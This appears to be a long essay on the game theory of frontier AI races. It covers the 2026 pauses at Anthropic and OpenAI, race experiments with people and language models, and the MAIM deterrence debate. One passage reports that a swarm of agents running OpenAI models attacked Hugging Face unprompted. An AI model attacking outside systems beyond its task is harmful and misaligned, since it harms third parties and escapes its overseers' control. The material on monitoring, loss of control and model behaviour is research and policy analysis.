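On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* also reports that the company had paused general release of new frontier models and pushed back full internal use of one. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to develop future models. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects such as alignment.

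None of these steps depends on rivals doing the same. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so they are not commitments in Schelling's sense. He wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, during which a much more capable model could do safety work but could not help build its successors. That would replace one company's voluntary choice with a rule that American rivals could not profit from breaking, provided someone could detect a breach.

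Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Like the 2023 pledge, this promise depends on Anthropic's own judgment of safety, not on what rivals do. But the 2023 policy tied the pause to written safety requirements, whereas outsiders could not tell when Anthropic's leaders had come to this belief. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters. A clear yes would not bind Anthropic, but rivals and governments would then know that the company was open to a matching agreement.

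OpenAI's proposal of the same day is closer to something companies could write into such an agreement. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. OpenAI proposes to measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This gives companies a common trigger, but perplexity does not measure how dangerous a model is, and companies would need an outside check on the figures they reported. OpenAI also asked other developers to join it in declaring that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, though a company could sign that declaration without accepting any particular limit.

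Even without a promise, a company might persuade a rival that it sincerely wants restraint by pausing at a loss, but this doesn't prove sincerity, because an insincere company can gain more per round if the rival pauses too. Using the payoffs in the tables, suppose A pauses alone for one round, which lowers its payoff by 1, and B responds by pausing. If A has stag-hunt payoffs, it pauses alongside B and gets 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2 in each later round. If A has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it races while B is paused and gets 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4 per round until B notices. A's initial pause is more believable when B can detect racing quickly, because an insincere company's gain would then be brief.

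There is little sign yet that rivals have followed Anthropic. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post by Freedom Bunker, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also says that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, after the pretraining delay had begun. Google's releases came before Amodei's essay and probably reflect plans made months earlier, so they are weak evidence of how rivals respond to a pause.

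### Why would a company pause alone?

In the prisoner's dilemma table, a firm that cares only about its payoffs never pauses alone, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did. Either the pauses hurt the companies less than it seems, or the companies gained something from pausing that isn't included in the table.

Liability may explain part of OpenAI's decision. Its September pause came two months after a swarm of agents running its models, unprompted, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that keeps running a system after such a failure would find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care. Liability therefore gives a company a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do. That reason is weaker for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Liability also explains Anthropic's delay less well, since Amodei says no actual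 or suspected incident prompted the delay.

Amodei himself describes a reputational motive for Anthropic's caution. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in such practices. If caution attracts talented staff, a pause does Anthropic less harm than the lost weeks alone would. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more suspicious, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. A leader benefits from rules that hold everyone in their current positions, but this explains the call for common limits better than it explains a delay that Anthropic alone bears.

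A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker offers a simpler explanation, that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The published evidence can't rule this out, but a missed schedule is a weaker explanation for transferring more than 100 technical staff to safety work, if the transfers last. The blog also reports that Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in late October and described it as a way to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If that report is right, Anthropic gave its security reason before the essay, in a document for which investors can sue over false statements.

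Protecting the weights could make a pause worthwhile even for a company that cares only about the race. Suppose a theft would wipe out a company's lead, and six weeks of security work would prevent it. A company 26 weeks ahead that paused to do the work would be sure to keep 20 weeks of its lead, which is better on average than not pausing if the chance of theft would otherwise exceed 6/26, or 23%. The threshold is 12% for a company 52 weeks ahead and 50% for one 12 weeks ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. The security motive is therefore much stronger if Anthropic mainly fears theft by a Chinese rival than if it mainly fears theft by OpenAI or Google.

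The remaining explanation is that a disaster would destroy the company's own future profits. If a six-week delay costs 3% of those profits, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a company-ending disaster by more than about three percentage points. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find equilibria of this kind, in which the leader stops until safety work or its rival catches up. But pausing alone does not help the company if a racing rival would cause the same disaster anyway, as the RAND model assumes. It makes sense only if the company's own system is a large part of the danger it faces. The incidents of 2026 make that plausible for attacks by runaway agents, but less so for a global catastrophe.

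Liability and fear of another accident seem to best explain OpenAI's pause, while security and reputation seem to better explain Anthropic's delay. None of these motives requires a company to expect its rivals to pause. The two pauses are therefore evidence against a prisoner's dilemma in which a company that holds back only loses its lead, but they do not show that the companies are in a stag hunt.

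Anthropic's decision in January should help distinguish between the explanations. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A company protecting its weights would resume once they were secure, whatever its rivals had done, while a company hoping for a matching pause would have a reason to wait longer if OpenAI and Google slowed down too.

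## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

Outsiders can only guess at a company's payoffs when it pauses development, but researchers set the payoffs in an experiment, so they can compare what the players do with what a model predicts. The two main experiments on AI races use a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues built in *To regulate or not* (2019) to study how risky habits spread among firms that copy each other.

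### A race in which firms copy success

Two firms need W rounds of safe work to finish. In each round, a firm plays either safe, which costs c and moves it one step forward, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is above 1. The firms also sell products along the way and split a benefit b each round in proportion to their speed. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a firm earns the following in one round.

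| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

The full model adds a chance that unsafe play is discovered, in which case the firm loses that round's benefit. In the table, this chance is zero.

The firm that finishes first wins a prize B, and firms that tie share it. Unsafe play is better in any single round, but it can cause a setback that wipes out everything the firm has earned. The probability of a setback is p for a firm that always plays unsafe and p/2 for one that plays unsafe half the time.

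Han and colleagues measure success by the average payoff per round. Take B = 10,000 and W = 100. The prize is then worth 100 per round to a safe firm that wins alone, and 150 to an unsafe one, which finishes in two-thirds of the time. Their formulas give these averages for firms that always do the same thing:

| Firm against rival | p = 20% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
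| Safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against safe | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

At 60% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 90% it is a stag hunt. At 20%, as at 60%, unsafe play is the better choice whatever the rival does, but at 20% both firms prefer mutual unsafe play to mutual safety.

Each firm in this model belongs to a population of 100 and changes strategy mainly by copying other firms, not by calculating its best choice. When it compares itself with a firm that earns D more, it copies that firm's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. At β = 0.1, the value Han and colleagues use, a firm copies one that earns 10 more 73% of the time. Occasionally a firm tries a strategy at random. The model predicts the share of time the population spends on each strategy, and doesn't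 require rational players or common knowledge.

Copying also favors one of the two equilibria in a stag hunt, whereas Nash's definition allows both. A large population spends most of its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, where players use the strategy that earns more on average against a rival equally likely to play safe or unsafe. At p = 90%, safe play earns 25.8 by this measure and unsafe play earns 11.5, so safe play spreads. At p = 70%, the game is still a stag hunt, but unsafe play earns 34.4 and spreads instead.

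### When unsafe play spreads, and who would want it to

If the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p. Firms earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if p exceeds 1 − 1/s, and safe play spreads if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, firms drift into unsafe play even though all would earn more if all were safe, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. They consider it harmful below 33% and unnecessary above 78%. With more than two firms in a race, the range that needs regulation grows because a single unsafe firm is enough to beat all the safe ones.

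They also include firms that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, copying hardly helps, because a rival that was unsafe in the first round keeps its lead.

In a very long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and firms can be too careful. If unsafe play is detected half the time, the model's formulas imply that safe play spreads at any level of risk, even though the firms would earn more from mutual unsafe play when the risk, p, is below 33%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

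That advice depends on their measure of social welfare, the average payoff of the firms. They show that the results for short races still hold if a setback also hits the other racers, but the measure leaves out everyone outside the race. The lower threshold also depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes a prize won in two-thirds of the time worth 1.5 times as much. That makes sense if the winner can go straight on to another race of the same kind, but AGI would arrive only once. If we count total payoffs instead, two unsafe firms share the same prize as two safe ones and add a risk of losing it, so mutual safety is better at any risk above roughly zero. Safe play then spreads only when p exceeds two-thirds, whatever the value of s. As a result, there is no range of risk in which society should welcome unsafe play in a short race, and the dilemma extends from roughly zero risk up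 to 67%.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues extended the model by placing players on networks that determine who competes with whom. The results barely changed on a grid where every player has the same number of rivals, but unsafe play fell markedly in networks where a few players have many rivals and most have few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-chosen minority. However, their simulations have at least 100 players, whereas the handful of leading AI developers all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021), Han and three co-authors added peer sanctions and rewards. Sanctions could slow unsafe firms but could also suppress useful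 innovation, a problem that rewards for safe firms avoided.

### 340 people in a two-pound race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the model into an online experiment, reported in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. After passing a comprehension test, each played one race as a company against an anonymous stranger. The payoffs in each round were those in the first table above. A safe choice moved the player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.

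Each race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants also received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes.

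Suppose each player is either always safe or always unsafe, and let p be the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, two safe players can expect 59 units each. A player who is unsafe against a safe rival can expect 121.6(1 − p), and two unsafe players 68(1 − p) each. A safe player facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. Comparing these gives Domingos and Han's thresholds:

- Below about 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe.
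- From there to about 0.921, mutual safety and mutual unsafe play are both equilibria.
- Above about 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe.

The 60% and 90% groups therefore both played a stag hunt, but playing safe required much more trust in the rival at 60%. The same payoffs imply that a player in that group should play safe only if at least 68% confident that the rival will too, compared with 3% in the 90% group.

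The participants didn't behave as if they had noticed. From the second round on, they chose unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate paid task didn't predict unsafe play either. The 10% group chose unsafe more often than the other two, but this comparison is weaker because Domingos and Han added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and because 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

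The predictions change when players can respond to each other. Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe. Always playing safe is then never an equilibrium, because a rival can play unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win with little risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that rival has a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 units instead of 59. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, the equilibrium strategies are to always play unsafe or to start unsafe and then copy. When it is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy.

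Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who later ran the same race with language models, report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that this version predicts unsafe play of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% in the three groups when strategies spread by strong imitation (β = 2). Participants' actual rates varied far less between groups. Domingos and Han obtain a better fit by lowering β to 0.01 and raising the rate of random experimentation to 5%. But at β = 0.01 a player copies someone who earns 50 units more only 62% of the time, so the model fits mainly because its players almost ignore their payoffs. The experiment also can't test imitation directly, because each participant played only one race and never saw other pairs' results.

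### Does falling behind make people take risks?

The result in the paper's title comes from an analysis that Domingos and Han had not planned. They looked at how each choice depended on the previous round and on the gap between the players. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. The p-value was 0.048, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 5% of the time if the lead had no effect. When they left out each participant's first choice as a predictor, the p-value rose to 0.113.

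The pattern also depends on the participant having played safe in the previous round. If they had just played unsafe, the same estimates imply that being ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely. In a simpler analysis that averages over all previous rounds, participants who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

Even a firmer result would not show that fear of losing was the cause. Unsafe play earns 1.4 units more than safe play in every round, and only winners can suffer a setback, so a player with no chance of catching up gains by playing unsafe every time. At a maximum risk of 90%, losing is an advantage. A player who starts safe against an always-unsafe rival and then copies it finishes half a step behind but averages 16.6 units, while two always-unsafe players tie and average 6.8 each. Losers would not have this protection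 in a race where one firm's disaster ruined everyone.

The evidence that people respond to their rival's last move is stronger. When a participant had played safe and the gap was average, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played unsafe. In Domingos and Han's planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the ratio was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. They warn that neither analysis establishes cause and effect. A future experiment could test for it by giving randomly chosen players a head start or by having a computer make some of the rival's moves.

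### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. They published results on unsafe play at each maximum risk for five of the models, and the table compares these five with people and with the evolutionary prediction.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with strong imitation | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
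| People, from round 2 | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, played unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds. Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every decision at 10% and in almost none at 90%, and its average suggests that it also played safe at 60%. This matches the thresholds for players who never change course. Opus 5 played unsafe where mutual unsafe play is the only equilibrium, and safe where mutual safety is also an equilibrium. It was therefore closer to the equilibrium predictions than people were.

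People differed from one another far more than repeated runs of one model did. A computer program compared the sequences of moves in 760 human and model records and placed similar ones together, which produced eleven groups and left 13% of the records unsorted. Human records appeared in all eleven groups, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records were in three groups and nearly all of the two Claude models' records were in two.

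A model can also play unsafe about as often as people do, but for different reasons. In the first five rounds, GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54% of the time and people 56%. But when Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in its predictions for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51%, although it played unsafe less than half as often as people.

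Instructions changed the models' play more than anything else in the study. Telling a model that its company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The human players' risk tolerance, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%), as the falling-behind account predicts. With a risk-tolerant executive, the pattern reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurred because unsafe play puts a player in the lead. The same problem complicates the human data, in which winners had played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

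Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its rate of unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33% depending on the story used to present the same game. These results are a reason for caution about small models, but they are little evidence about the larger ones, which Pham and colleagues did not test in the same way.

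### Language models in one-off games

*GT-HarmBench*, first released in February 2026, contains 1,535 scenarios based on six games in which each player chooses only once. The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken account for 1,186 of the scenarios. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves. The table shows how often both sides chose the actions with the highest total payoff, for all fifteen models together and for four of them individually.

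| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the figures still show how loosely the tested models followed game theory. In theory, a self-interested player should cooperate more readily in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash did, but Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more readily in the prisoner's dilemma.

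The wording also affected the models' choices. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, the models chose the prisoner's dilemma equilibrium 91% of the time. A test that uses only payoff tables would therefore make most of these models look more ruthless than they are in stories about weapons or elections.

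The researchers also told six models that the players had some way to coordinate. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides helped most, raising the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across all games. In chicken, however, binding contracts raised the share of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, and an exchange of messages raised it to 26%. Many models drove straight when told that the other side would swerve. That is the best reply to a rival who is sure to swerve, but if both sides receive the same assurance and act on it, they crash.

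### From small stakes to laboratories and states

The human experiment shows that people often fail to respond to a large change in risk even when they know the exact probabilities. This counts against using an equilibrium to predict how often ordinary players will take risks, but it is much weaker evidence about AI companies. A participant gained less than three pence by choosing unsafe in a round and had at most a few pounds to lose, so working out the odds was hardly worth the effort. A company with its future at stake would have staff to do the calculation. But no company knows its chance of disaster as precisely as the participants did, so it might respond to changes in risk no better.

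The tendency to answer an unsafe move with another is more likely to carry over, because it also appears in many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and is one of the strategies that can sustain cooperation between states. But it could be stronger or weaker among companies whose leaders know each other, negotiate and answer to governments than in two-player races between strangers. The experiment also left out any harm to the rival or the public, which is the main reason to worry about an AI race.

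Using language models in place of executives or officials would avoid the cost of recruiting them, but the choice of model could determine the result. In the same race, average unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Running one model a thousand times gives a precise measure of that model's behavior but doesn't measure how much real leaders differ. Adding a description of a cautious or aggressive leader doesn't solve the problem, because the models follow such descriptions far more closely than people follow their own attitude to risk. Simulated leaders would have to reproduce decisions that real leaders made under comparable conditions, including the spread of those decisions and how they changed when a rival moved, before anyone could rely on them. Until then, simulated players are mainly useful for finding faults in an experiment before people take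 part.

If a company or government lets a model negotiate or choose for it, the model's play in these experiments is direct evidence of what could happen. The decision-maker could then be one that cooperated 2% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma or one that cooperated 98% of the time. Because wording also affects play, whoever writes the instructions would have considerable power over the outcome.

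## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A player who fell behind in the experiments above could only take more risks, but a state that falls behind can also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that powerful states would sabotage any AI project that seemed about to threaten their survival, and that the prospect of sabotage can deter every state from seeking dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating reply.

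### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. They argue that the only state with superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Promises of peaceful use would not help. American assurances, for instance, would not reassure Russia. They think the most likely route to this dominance is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. A lead of a few months could then become insurmountable. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

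Other states would therefore have strong reasons to intervene, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they could. Frontier AI depends on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. Protecting these would take time and money that the leader needs for the race.

On this view, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and governments can choose only how orderly the threats are. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss which activities they would not tolerate, set out a ladder of responses from mild to severe, and avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also want inspections. Because they think no wary state would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, they see deterrence as a path to enforceable agreements.

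### The threat as a game

A small game shows what the threat needs in order to work. The leader moves first and either holds back or pushes ahead towards superintelligence. The rival then strikes or waits. All the numbers are invented:

- If the push succeeds, the leader gains G = 100 and the rival loses V = 100.
- The rival detects a push in time with probability t = 80%.
- A strike stops the push with probability w = 75%.
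- Striking costs the rival E = 70, mainly through the risk of war.
- A strike costs the leader H = 55, on top of any loss of the prize.

| Outcome | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back, rival waits | 0 | 0 |
| Leader pushes, rival waits | 100 | −100 |
| Leader pushes, rival strikes | −30 | −95 |
| Leader holds back, rival strikes by mistake | −55 | −70 |

The third row allows for the 25% chance that the strike fails. The leader's average payoff is then 25 − 55 = −30, and the rival's is −70 − 25 = −95.

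Backward induction starts with the rival's choice. Once the rival detects a push, it gets −95 by striking and −100 by waiting, so it strikes. In symbols, it strikes if wV exceeds E. The leader can foresee this. If the leader pushes, it has an 80% chance of −30 and a 20% chance of 100, for an average of −4. It gets 0 by holding back, so it holds back and the rival never has to strike.

Now let f be the probability of a false alarm, in which the rival strikes a leader that has held back. Restraint is then worth −fH to the leader, and the threat deters it if

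(t − f)H > (1 − tw)G.

Deterrence therefore has four conditions. The limits below apply when the other numbers stay the same.

- **The rival detects the push in time.** Here t must be above about 77%.
- **Sabotage works.** If w is below 70%, the rival won't strike, and the leader would push even if it did.
- **Striking costs the rival less than letting the leader succeed.** E must be below 75.
- **The rival leaves a restrained leader alone.** The false-alarm rate must be below about 7%.

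A rise of one percentage point in the risk of war can break the third condition and take the leader from fully deterred to not deterred at all. Suppose E is 70 because a strike has a 10% chance of starting a war in which the rival would lose 700. If the chance is 11% instead, E is 77 and the rival gets −102 by striking. It therefore waits, and the leader pushes ahead and gets its 100.

False alarms can do more damage. Suppose the rival can strike only after an alarm, and 10% of restrained leaders set one off. The leader then loses an average of 5.5 by holding back and 4 by pushing, so it pushes. The rival detects this and strikes 80% of the time.

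A false-alarm rate of 5% is within the limit, but it still rules out an equilibrium in which the leader always holds back. Every alarm would then be false, so a rival that understood this would ignore alarms, and the leader could safely push. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, with the leader pushing 47% of the time and the rival striking after 99% of alarms. Striking is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 93% sure that the alarm is real (70/75), and alarms are that reliable only if the leader pushes often. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the leader pushes 15% of the time. The rival could restore deterrence at the 5% rate by committing in advance to strike after every alarm, but it would then attack one in twenty leaders that held back.

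### Can the threat be strong enough?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which harms the actor even if the action succeeds. In the game, w stands for denial and H for punishment. Denial alone can't deter the leader. If H were zero, pushing would be worth 40 and holding back would be worth 0, so the leader would lose nothing by trying.

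Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, raised this objection in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI programme as by having it destroyed in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state determined to race, because it would have to spend resources on protection and might choose less dangerous methods of development. This is a smaller benefit than deterrence, but they also doubt that a state expecting a strong response would keep racing regardless of the consequences.

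MIRI doubts that sabotage can stop a rival from getting superintelligence, partly because developers can restart a damaged training run or go back to a version saved before the attack. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued more slowly. It concludes that states relying on MAIM would have to threaten wider punishment, with a greater danger of uncontrolled escalation. Two of the conditions then conflict. Raising H from 55 to 80 would give the leader more to fear, but if the heavier strike also raised the chance of war from 10% to 11%, the rival would no longer carry it out.

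The leader can also threaten to retaliate against sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest weakness of MAIM. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Faced with that threat, China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

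Delaney's later paper, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, combines these doubts into one estimate. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, it gives a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. Lowering every estimate by ten points gives 15%, and raising every estimate by ten points gives 39%. Delaney notes that the chance of the United States backing down also affects the earlier steps, since China is less likely to strike if it expects the United States to fight back.

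### RAND's sabotage game

In MAIM, if deterrence works, nobody has to carry out the threat. Root reaches a more pessimistic result in his 2026 RAND paper. He starts with a single-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other because sabotage is the dominant strategy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two countries' economies each grow by 5 without sabotage. An act of sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 1 and the target's by 4. Each country cares about relative power as well as wealth, so its payoff is its own growth minus half its rival's.

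| | Country 2 cooperates | Country 2 sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 cooperates** | 2.5, 2.5 | −1, 3.5 |
| **Country 1 sabotages** | 3.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Sabotage raises a country's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does. If both countries cared only about their own growth, sabotage would be a pure loss, so neither would attempt it. The dilemma arises once each puts a weight of more than one quarter on its rival's growth.

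In this game, each country chooses without seeing what the other has done, so restraint does not protect it from sabotage. The fourth condition for deterrence therefore fails. The ability to sabotage can keep the peace if states use it only in response to a dangerous push, but it can depress both economies if they use it whatever their rival does. MIRI's exercises look more like the second case.

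Root then adds three complications: the arrival of "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each makes competition fiercer and the relationship less stable. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* uses "wonder weapons" to mean capabilities that could overwhelm any enemy system. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repetition can sustain restraint in RAND's 2025 game of acceleration, at least while a breakthrough is some way off.

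The final version includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could make cooperation on nonproliferation worthwhile. In the invented table, cooperation becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, if each act of sabotage also creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by more than 1.

### Red lines and hidden projects

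A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, worry about "salami slicing", where the leader advances in steps that are each too small to justify a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AIs designing its successors without human help would be a clear enough line. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals, for example, have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly what would qualify. Similarly, Delaney notes that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

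In the game, a vague threat may make the leader more cautious, but it also increases the chance that the rival attacks a leader that believed it was holding back. The mild first steps of an escalation ladder would reduce that danger by warning the leader before the rival does anything worse.

MIRI also objects that a fully automated research programme is about the latest point at which anyone could react, and that such a programme might reach superintelligence before rivals noticed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that getting there would take months or years, according to most projections. Their strategy depends on those longer projections being right, because the rival must usually detect a push in time to react.

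Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can observe a rival's AI project well enough for threats of sabotage to deter it. His article in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Its developers credited better algorithms, which are harder to observe than chips and data centres. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might also mistake this for a push towards superintelligence. Arnold expects both governments to make observation harder through secrecy and disinformation.

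Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That defence is sound only if states would be ready to strike even without MAIM, since a false alarm does little harm to the leading state if its rival has no plans to attack. Mazarr sees no sign that either the United States or China yet expects a sudden strategic defeat (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

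Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. MIRI proposes earlier red lines, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. These would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, so the leader would give up more by holding back and the threat would have to be stronger.

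Computing power may also become harder to find. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could spread training across many sites or move it underground. In the example, a fall in w from 75% to 69% is enough to end deterrence, so the leader has a strong incentive to protect its project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable.

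Hendrycks and Khoja see heavy protection as a warning, because a state that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But security also keeps out criminals and spies, so the signal is ambiguous. Anthropic says it delayed its next model partly to improve security, and a foreign government could read that as caution or preparation.

A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending the paper, suggests that theft can count as sabotage. A rival that steals the leader's model narrows the gap between them, which lowers both G and V without stopping anyone's work. But Delaney notes that China might have too little computing power to keep up even with the same models.

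### Striking too soon or never

Critics disagree about whether states would strike on weak evidence or be too afraid to strike. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predict a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". According to Arnold, this could develop because each side expects an attack if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so has a reason to attack first. Wildeford and Delaney, by contrast, think fear of escalation could stop a state from striking at all.

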